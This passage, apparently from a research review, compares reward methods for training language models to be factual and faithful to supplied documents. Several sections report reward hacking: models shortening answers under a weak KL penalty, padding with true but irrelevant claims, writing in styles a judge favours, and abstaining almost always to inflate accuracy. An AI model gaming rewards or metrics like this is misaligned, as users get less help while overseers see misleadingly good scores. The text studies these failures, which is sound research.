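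The long-form hallucination rate in the table is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and questions about rare people, places and other subjects. The short-form rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA and GPQA. PopQA covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, adjusted for length. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

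| Training | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

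The two factual rewards are only 3 points apart on long answers. They differ more on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where the model's score fell by 12.5 points with the VeriScore reward and by less than 1 with Binary RAR. The researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps because its scores on tests of general usefulness were falling. On Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a larger lead on long answers, reducing hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore reduced it to 46.9%.

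The quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised its score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail than to accuracy.

On biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). The number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. In an answer about US states named after royalty, the original model made false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model left out those statements and added other relevant examples.

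The comparison doesn't show that every graded reward damages general quality. The researchers' description implies that their VeriScore reward was the share of supported claims, with no separate relevance term. Adding such a term raised the win rate in the Meta study, so a version that included it would have been a stronger baseline.

### Abstention on short questions

Training on chat requests also made Qwen3-8B more cautious on short questions. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the reported error rates and the accuracy of attempted answers.

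| Outcome | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Abstained | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, abstentions rose by 46.8 percentage points, while correct answers fell by only 2.4. The result was less favourable on GPQA, where abstentions rose by 26.3 points and correct answers fell by 4.6. The model abstained more on PopQA, where its attempts had been less accurate, as the formula for uncertain questions predicts.

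The model had retained its knowledge. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy rose slightly, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

Even so, only 40% of the model's attempted answers on PopQA were right. A developer who penalized each mistake as heavily as TruthRL does would want the model to abstain more often.

### Which parts of the reward matter

The model stays useful only if the KL penalty is strong enough. With β at 0.001, the model earned its points with very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The experiment shows that models can cheat this way when the penalty is weak, contrary to the lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which states that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". Mroueh also cites earlier work in which a weak KL penalty led to reward hacking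 even though a program could check the rewarded property exactly.

The researchers tried three other rewards to see whether the gains came from the binary score, the test for contradiction or the judge. All three rewards lowered the quality of general answers.

One reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model raised this score by adding true but less relevant statements. An answer with one false claim in ten scores 90%, and adding ten true claims raises it to 95%. Under Binary RAR, the same answer scores 0 with or without the additions because one claim is false.

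Another variant gave 1 point if VeriScore was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It remained sensitive to the answer's style, which suggests that a binary score alone isn't enough. An answer can also pass such a threshold with many unsupported claims.

The third variant used the same judge and passages, but the judge gave a rating from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the judge rated highly. A yes-or-no verdict makes this harder, although a judge could still miss errors more often in some styles than in others.

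### A stricter reward that demands support

In their follow-up study, Wang and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward that failed an answer if any sentence was unsupported. Half of the training requests came with documents. For the rest, the judge could use its own knowledge.

Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but its average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7 and its win rate on creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. The first two changes were larger for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51% while its average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

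In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty of 0.2 points for answers too short to judge. This stops the most extreme shortening, but an answer just above the limit can still omit most of what the user wanted.

Weights of 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for checklist coverage and 0.1 for relevance gave a better balance. With these weights, 27% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported and its creative writing win rate rose to 29.2%. An answer with one unsupported sentence could still earn half the total reward, so the model had a reason to include useful content even when it wasn't certain of every sentence.

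These losses contrast with Binary RAR's nearly unchanged AlpacaEval score. Requiring support may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different training requests, judges and tests of general quality.

### Calibration-Aware Generation

Binary RAR assigns one score to the whole answer, so the score doesn't identify which claim was wrong. Calibration-Aware Generation, which Luo and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead trains a model to label the reliability of each step in its reasoning and build the answer from the reliable steps. It uses supervised training, and the paper compares it with Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward as baselines.

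To prepare the training data, the model reasons and answers as usual. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against search results, and the step is labelled reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps, without adding new information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, and later produces both without search.

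The threshold is in effect the confidence at which including a step breaks even. Thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. If leaving out a step scores zero, a threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a penalty for a wrong step that is two-thirds of the reward for a correct one.

The table gives averages over five sets of long questions. Precision is the percentage of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims as a percentage of each set's target, capped at 100%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated for each answer.

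| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Qwen3-8B combined | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

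Binary RAR's gains are much smaller here than in the original experiments. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. In the original study, its hallucination rate on biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, so its precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter run could produce such a small change. The studies also measured results with different judges, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gain in one study and none in the other.

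The Llama results are also unexpected, because binary RAR doesn't reward extra claims, yet recall rose by 13 points and precision hardly changed. The VeriScore reward produced almost the same result, so the increase may have come from something the two runs shared, such as the preliminary training that taught Llama to reason before answering.

Calibration-Aware Generation had the highest combined score for both models, but it also had more help, because GPT-5 rewrote its training answers and VeriScore supplied its reliability labels as well as the final scores. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of labelling each step. A better test is to remove the labels but keep the rewritten answers, which lowered Llama's combined score from 61.1 to 55.7 on biographies and from 77.0 to 75.7 on a set of general instructions.

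Luo and colleagues also changed some of the labels after the model had written them. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the final answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the model was using the labels to decide what to include. With the normal labels, Qwen3-8B's final answers were 63% shorter than before training, while its average recall fell by only 6 points. For smaller models, a second stage of training on a larger model's token probabilities recovered some of the lost detail. It raised Qwen3-8B's recall from 73.1% to 76.8% and lowered its precision by about 1 point.

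## An independent test of five factuality training methods

Most of the results so far come from the teams that designed the rewards. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five factuality training methods, first in each method's own setup and then on one shared base model. They could not reproduce any of the five in full, and on the shared model, none clearly beat the version without the extra training.

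### The five methods

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write biographies, using examples from a copy of the model that could look facts up. About 55% of the claims in those examples were correct, compared with 39% in the model's unaided biographies. Yet the model trained on them scored only 36%, slightly below the 38% it reached after training on its own text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), with the looked-up biographies as the better answers and the model's own as the worse ones, lowered the score to 24%. The researchers concluded that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to state things it doesn't know. FLAME therefore trains the model on its own answers to factual requests, then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by their share of correct claims and to other pairs ranked by how well they follow instructions.

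*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer rather than a preferred and a rejected answer to compare. It labelled single sentences as well as whole answers. A sentence is good if the evidence supports all its claims, and an answer is good if its F1@100 is above 75%. F1@100 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall measured against a target of 100 supported claims. With Google's Gemma-2B, F1@100 rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, so most of the gain came from longer answers.

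*KnowRL* gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It also adds or subtracts a point for formatting, and adds up to one point for the share of facts in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports. With the three answer values alone, the break-even confidence is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds, compared with 50% for TruthRL. In the version Amatya and colleagues describe, only wrong answers receive the credit for supported facts. If Wikipedia supports half the facts, a wrong answer scores −0.5 instead of −1, and the break-even confidence falls to 60%.

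FactGRPO is the reward from Chen and colleagues for the share of supported claims, with smaller terms for detail and relevance.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question and uses them to label the question. If at least one answer is correct, the model "has knowledge", and if all six mean the same thing, it is "honest", even when all six are wrong. The label is added to the prompt, and PPO then trains the model with 1 point for a correct answer plus a value from −2 to +2 that depends on the label. As printed, this second value is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't favour one answer over another. An abstention also earns no more than a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is zero. After training, a separate model revises each answer using retrieved passages.

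### Results in the original setups

The table compares the published gains with those that Amatya and colleagues measured, in percentage points.

| Method and measure | Published gain | Reproduced gain |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: correct claims in biographies, compared with standard training | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FactAlign: F1@100 of the released Llama-3-8B model | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| FactAlign: F1@100 of Gemma-2B, retrained | 24.8 | −2.6 |
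| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| FactGRPO: precision on factual requests | 19.5 | 2.8 |
| FAITH: precision added by PPO | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The researchers retrained FLAME's full 70-billion-parameter model. The factual gain was about half the published one, and contrary to the published claim, the model became less helpful. A GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the standard model 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The researchers had to use substitutes for the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and for the original version of the judge, which is no longer available. These substitutes may explain some of the difference.

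The failed FactAlign run left out the general conversation data that Huang and Chen mixed into their training. In Huang and Chen's own run without that data, F1@100 also fell, from 61.7% to 61.3%. The gain therefore seems to require both the general data and the factual labels. The released model did produce 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than its starting model.

The FactGRPO result is weak evidence about the method, because the run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The number of supported claims per answer fell slightly, whereas it rose in the Meta study.

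Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied the missing data for the retrieval step and confirmed that it had lost the settings for Llama 3. The data arrived too late for the experiments, so the FAITH results leave out the retrieval step. The reward printed in the FAITH paper gives the model no incentive to abstain, and the reproduced model never did, although FAITH's own labels marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown.

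### When KnowRL collapses into abstention

The reproductions of KnowRL either almost never abstained or ended up abstaining on nearly everything. The outcome depended on whether the model first had supervised training on worked examples, and on the reinforcement learning settings, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The released code sets this rate ten times higher than the paper does.

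| Supervised training first | Settings | Abstained, first fifth of training (%) | Abstained, last fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paper | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No | Paper | 7.2 | 96.8 |
| Yes | Released code | 0.9 | 98.4 |
| No | Released code | 65.2 | 100.0 |

The collapse follows from the reward. These small models get most hard factual questions wrong, so their chance of being right is usually far below two thirds, where abstaining earns more than answering. The run that avoided the collapse probably did so because it rarely sampled an abstention that GRPO could reinforce. In a separate check, supervised training had cut abstentions from 22.7% to 3.7%. The run that avoided the collapse also stopped after 150 steps, so it doesn't show whether the model would have kept answering.

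The researchers also found a bug in the released code, which removed a formatting tag before the reasoning reached the fact checker. As a result, the checker found 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8. Fixing the bug did not prevent the collapse.

KnowRL's released model shows how abstention can make accuracy look better. In a test of 500 SimpleQA questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the abstention rate rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

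The results in *KnowRL* itself show a milder version of this. After training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abstained on 40.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions, up from 20.3%, and its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. It gave five correct answers before training and five after. Most of the change came from the reward for abstaining. Without the reasoning check, the rate of wrong answers was 60.7%, only 3 points higher. When abstaining lost a point instead of earning one, the rate was 78.7%, about the same as before training.

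### Results on a shared base model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 questions from TruthfulQA (a set built around common misconceptions), 490 requests for biographies and 248 other factual requests. They used VeriScore to check the long answers against web search results. For a second version of these scores, they also used a language model to remove claims irrelevant to the request.

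All values in the table are percentages except the number of claims. "Relevant precision" is the share of claims that are both supported and relevant. "Relevant F1" combines this share with recall, measured against a target of 20 claims.

| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
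| Before training | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. FAITH improved relevant precision on biographies, but the biographies it produced were about three words long and contained 0.6 claims on average. FactGRPO raised relevant F1 on biographies by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this gain was no longer significant with a recall target of 23 claims instead of 20.

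The losses were larger. FactGRPO more than tripled the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, because the model abstained on 41% of the questions instead of 81%. The drop came from the supervised stage, which taught the model to reason before answering and left the abstention rate at 42%. Reinforcement learning barely changed that rate, even though its reward gives the model almost no reason to abstain.

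The same was true of the other methods that began with supervised training. The later stage changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than 3 points. The benchmark therefore mainly tests the supervised data, and it can't show what longer reinforcement learning would do.

Other limits of the experiment make the lack of gains less conclusive. To save memory, the researchers trained only small sets of added weights, called adapters, and left the model's original weights unchanged. They ran each method once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. On SimpleQA, the original model got only 34 of 1,000 questions right, which makes a small gain hard to detect. FLAME was also at a disadvantage because its supervised examples came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, although its main principle is that a model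 should learn from its own answers.

The study did not test TruthRL or Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. *KnowRL* included TruthRL's reward as a baseline, and the DeepSeek model trained with it got 61.0% of the SimpleQA questions wrong and abstained on 37.7%, which is close to KnowRL's own result. In the comparison described earlier, Luo and colleagues found only small gains from Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward.

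### Rewards for length, format and brevity

Amatya and colleagues argue that the rewards favour features of an answer other than accuracy. The clearest case is FactGRPO, which gives a true claim the same credit whether or not it helps answer the question. When they asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the answer said that the model had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and listed some famous ones. Almost all of this was true, so the answer scored 0.93 on the share term. An average biography from the untrained model, with 12 supported claims out of 27.6, would score about 0.42.

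Chen and colleagues added the relevance term to prevent such answers, but it adds at most 0.1 to the score. Even with the full bonus, the average biography would score 0.52, far below the score for the general remarks about garden design. The Suarez answer came from the first run, which left out the relevance term by mistake. In the second run, which included it, biographies with more irrelevant claims still tended to receive higher rewards.

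This shows that irrelevant claims can raise the reward, but the evidence that training made them more common is weaker. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the models that gave long answers. The highest was 46%. On the other factual requests, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13. The much longer runs in the Meta study, described earlier, are better evidence of this kind of reward hacking.

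KnowRL and FAITH had a different problem because their rewards were designed for short questions with a stored answer. On open requests, KnowRL's model did not produce the expected formatting tags. The fact checker also looked up Wikipedia pages by title, and open requests have no title. The verdict on the final answer was therefore the only useful part of the reward. KnowRL's biographies became slightly longer, and their precision fell by 7 points.

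FAITH's reward accepts an answer if it contains the stored answer or is contained in it, so a fragment can earn full credit. But most of the shortening of biographies happened before reinforcement learning. Their average length fell from 274 words to 3 during supervised training on short answers and was still 3 after PPO.

The researchers also used each method's reward to score the answers of every model except FAITH's, whose answers were too short to compare. In most cases, they adjusted for length. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's, while the KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored FLAME's higher. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers much higher than the others, but only because all the others failed its format check.

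### How much the scores depend on the measurement

Some scoring choices changed the results more than any training method did. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that gave long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

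VeriScore was also unreliable at extracting claims. When it processed the same answers twice, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. It sometimes counted a song title alone as a claim, or counted the same fact twice in slightly different words.

How answers without claims are scored matters most when answers are very short. On the general factual requests, FAITH's precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when the researchers left them out. Raising the recall target from 5 claims to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. On short questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA verdicts, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the other models.

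To measure VeriScore's accuracy, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They used the same kind of evidence as VeriScore, up to ten search results per claim, and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and on those VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

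Such a judge underestimates precision. If it accepts 40 claims out of 100 and rejects 60, these rates imply that about 39 of the accepted claims and 21 of the rejected ones are supported, so the true precision would be about 60%, not 40%. This correction is only rough, because the researchers chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims instead of a random sample, and the rates leave out claims on which they disagreed.

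The language model that checked relevance had a similar bias. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the models probably made fewer irrelevant claims than the filtered scores suggest.

In training, wrongful rejections do the most damage when the reward requires every claim to be supported. In the example above, the judge wrongly rejects 21 of the 60 supported claims, or 35%. If these errors were independent, an answer with ten claims, all supported, would pass only about 1% of the time.

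## Rewarding agreement with a supplied document, even when the document is wrong: CANOE

If researchers decide what each document says before training begins, a program can compare the model's answer with a stored one, which avoids the errors of a language model judge. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with CANOE, a method for training models to follow a supplied document. Half of CANOE's training documents are deliberately false, and for those the model earns its reward by giving the document's false answer.

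### Documents with known answers

Si and colleagues collected about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the fact that Super Mario comes from Japan has the subject "Super Mario", the relation "country of origin" and the object "Japan". GPT-4o turned facts like this into short documents, each with a question, and the object of the fact became the stored answer. The final training set has 10,000 examples of four kinds.

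| Kind of document | Examples | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find a fact that the document states |
| Reasoning required | 2,000 | Connect up to four facts |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Find the relevant passage among up to three, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Give the document's answer, which is false in the world |

To make a counterfactual document, GPT-4o first replaced the object of a true fact with a similar real one, then wrote the document as if the altered fact were true. For example, if it replaced Japan with South Korea, the document would state that Super Mario comes from South Korea, and the stored answer to a question about the character's country of origin would be "South Korea".

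CANOE samples seven answers to each question. If three are "South Korea" and four are "Japan", rewarding matches with the stored answer gives the opposite result from an ordinary closed-book reward.

| Answer | CANOE's accuracy reward | Advantage | Closed-book reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "South Korea" (three answers) | 1 | 1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| "Japan" (four answers) | 0 | −0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |

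Because half the documents are false, the model has to read them to score well. If they were all true, a model could earn the point by recalling where Super Mario came from, without reading the text. With the false documents included, a model that relies on memory can earn at most about half of the accuracy points.

### The three rewards

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The total reward is

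reward = accuracy + proxy + format

Each term is 0 or 1. Accuracy is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the stored one. Format is 1 if the response has the three required parts. The proxy term scores the long answer, which a program can't check by matching text. CANOE replaces the document with the long answer and asks the model the same question again. The proxy term is 1 if the model then gives the stored short answer.

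Si and colleagues added the proxy because training on short answers alone damaged the model's writing. Exact-match scoring gives a point for "South Korea" but none for a good paragraph that contains those words, so the model learned to copy a short phrase from the document whatever the task. When asked for the type and definition of a dance, a model trained this way answered "Ballet". It summarized an article about a struggling comedy club as "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o gave its long answers an average quality rating of 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full reward.

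The proxy tests only whether the long answer conveys one fact. The answer "Super Mario comes from South Korea and first appeared in a board game in 1975" would pass, even if the document mentioned no board game. A copy of the whole document would also pass. Si and colleagues tried a length reward to discourage copying, but it made no significant difference to the results. The proxy can also reject a faithful answer. If the model reads "Super Mario comes from South Korea" in the long answer but still answers "Japan" from memory, the long answer doesn't earn the proxy reward.

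Declining to answer earns no accuracy reward and normally no proxy reward, so the break-even confidence is zero. This does no harm during training, because the documents contain the answers, but the model gets no practice with documents that lack them. One published example may show this effect. Given passages and asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that the passages did not specify. The trained version found a television character who exclaims "Opa!" after breaking plates, and suggested that Greeks might say the same. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement. The reward also does not require the model to quote or cite the document.

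### Results by task

Si and colleagues compared CANOE with three other ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct: supervised training on the same 10,000 examples; Context-DPO, which uses pairs of faithful and unfaithful short answers; and SCOPE, which uses preference training on a single task, in this case summarization.

ConFiQA, CNQ and FaithEval supply false documents. FiQA has the same questions as ConFiQA but true documents, and FollowRAG supplies retrieved passages that may not contain the answer. For these five tests, the table gives the percentage of responses that include the expected answer. The last three tests require longer responses, and for these the table gives the percentage in which an automatic checker, MiniCheck, found every statement supported by the document.

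| Test | Before | Supervised | Context-DPO | SCOPE | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, false documents | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 80.9 |
| CNQ, false documents | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 73.4 |
| FaithEval, false documents | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 74.6 |
| FiQA, true documents | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.9 |
| FollowRAG, retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
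| XSum, summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| WikiLarge, simplified text | 77.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| CLAPNQ, long answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 64.9 |

Supervised training on the same examples helped on ConFiQA and CNQ but made the model worse on FaithEval and halved its score on FollowRAG. CANOE improved every score. Its gain on FaithEval is the most informative of the false-document results, because FaithEval's multiple-choice science questions are quite unlike the training data. ConFiQA is much closer to that data, since Si and colleagues chose subjects and relations the same way ConFiQA's creators did.

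The headline average gain of 22.6 points is based on exact matching, which also favors short answers, for most of the short tests. On FiQA, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, largely because the original model gave correct answers in longer sentences. When any response that includes the expected answer counts as correct, the average gain is 16.2 points.

The gains on long answers are smaller. On CLAPNQ, 35% of the trained model's answers still contained at least one statement that MiniCheck classified as unsupported. The proxy would miss many errors of this kind.

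The false documents accounted for only part of the improvement. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, about three quarters of the gain remained. Average accuracy on the short tests was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method and 51.9% before training.

Training a model to repeat falsehoods might also damage its own knowledge. Si and colleagues tested this by removing the documents from FaithEval and asking for the true answers. They report that the trained models were as accurate as the original models. But these questions cover common knowledge, so the test would not detect whether the trained models had become more likely to repeat the particular false facts in their training documents.

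In 2025, the trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also had higher average scores than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the FaithEval questions correctly without a document, but when given a false document, it followed it on only 47.5%. Newer models follow false documents much more readily, so these comparisons are now of historical interest.

### When to follow a document

Researchers test models with false documents because, when a document is true, a correct answer could come from either the document or the model's memory. *FIDES* (2026) adds that with ordinary retrieval, a wrong answer may mean that the search found poor evidence or that the model ignored good evidence. Supplying a fixed passage with one fact changed isolates the second problem. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) separately measures a model's accuracy on the original document and its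 response when the crucial evidence changes.

How researchers falsify the document can affect the result. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that rewriting a passage can also change its sentence structure and the position of the evidence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, traces an apparent contradiction between two earlier studies to a similar problem. In one, researchers swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent new text, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A swapped name can clash with the rest of a passage, which can make the model less likely to follow it.

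Jeripity Venkata then tested five more recent models on questions from PopQA. Each question came with one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the real director was Gus Trikonis). The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the false sentence. The first column covers 450 questions, and the other two cover 100.

| Model | No instruction | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
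|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 100 | 71 |

A model's earlier answer also affected how often it followed the false sentence. After answering the question from memory in the same conversation, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84% of the time and DeepSeek V3 did so 53% of the time.

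These results suggest that the instruction should determine which answer earns the reward. CANOE always rewards the document's answer. Using its reward to train a model that answers from web searches would make the model easier to correct with new information but also easier to mislead.

### Whether reinforcement learning favours memory or evidence

Reinforcement learning might make models rely too heavily on memory, since a remembered answer is usually right. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle game. The evidence in the game is a series of failed moves instead of a document, but the design makes it possible to calculate how much the model should trust that evidence.

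The model faces a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The probability π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is better when π is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, so the best strategy is to switch after two failures.

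Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who switched with these probabilities. They then applied GRPO with a reward for solving the puzzle. This lowered the models' probability of choosing the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. When the lock changed in 30% of games, one failure was enough to justify switching, and GRPO raised the probability after one failure from 67% to 84%. GRPO moved the models toward whichever choice earned more reward, whether that meant trusting the evidence more or less.

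This worked only if the models already switched often enough. The researchers also made early switching rarer in the original games. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training made the hammer even less likely.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. If each attempt has a chance q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one winning switch with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Runs with about 35 such groups expected learned to switch half the time, and those with about 80 did so nine times in ten. If q is 1 in 1,000 and each group has eight attempts, a run needs about 4,400 groups to reach an expected 35 with a winning switch. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch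 that had seemed out of reach.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. But the same principle helps explain why CANOE could learn from false documents. Llama already gave the document's answer to 58% of the ConFiQA questions before training, so GRPO had many successes to reinforce.

### ReCon: rewarding the true answer when sources disagree

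*ReCon* rewards factually correct answers and leaves the model to decide which source to trust. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) warn the model in its prompt that the documents may be unreliable. The model should use a reliable document if there is one, and otherwise rely on its own knowledge if it is confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0.

The training questions come from ConflictBANK, which pairs each question with one correct document and three misleading ones. Ma and colleagues first ask the model each question without documents, then choose the documents based on its answer.

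| Answer from memory | Conflict among documents | Conflict between documents and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | One correct document and one to three misleading ones | Only misleading documents |
| Wrong | One correct document and one to three misleading ones | Only a correct document |

If the only document gives South Korea as Super Mario's country of origin, but the model has learned that the character comes from Japan, CANOE rewards the answer "South Korea", whereas ReCon rewards "Japan".

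In this design, either the model's memory or at least one document always contains the true answer. When memory is wrong, the model can use only clues in the text to tell the correct document from the misleading ones. High scores on ConflictBANK may therefore partly reflect patterns in how its misleading documents were written.

Ma and colleagues argue that when both kinds of conflict appear in one training run, the kind that produces larger advantages dominates the updates. They measure the size of the advantages by their average absolute value. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the answers in a group is correct, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)). It is 0.8 when one answer in five is correct, and 0 when all the answers are wrong or all are correct.

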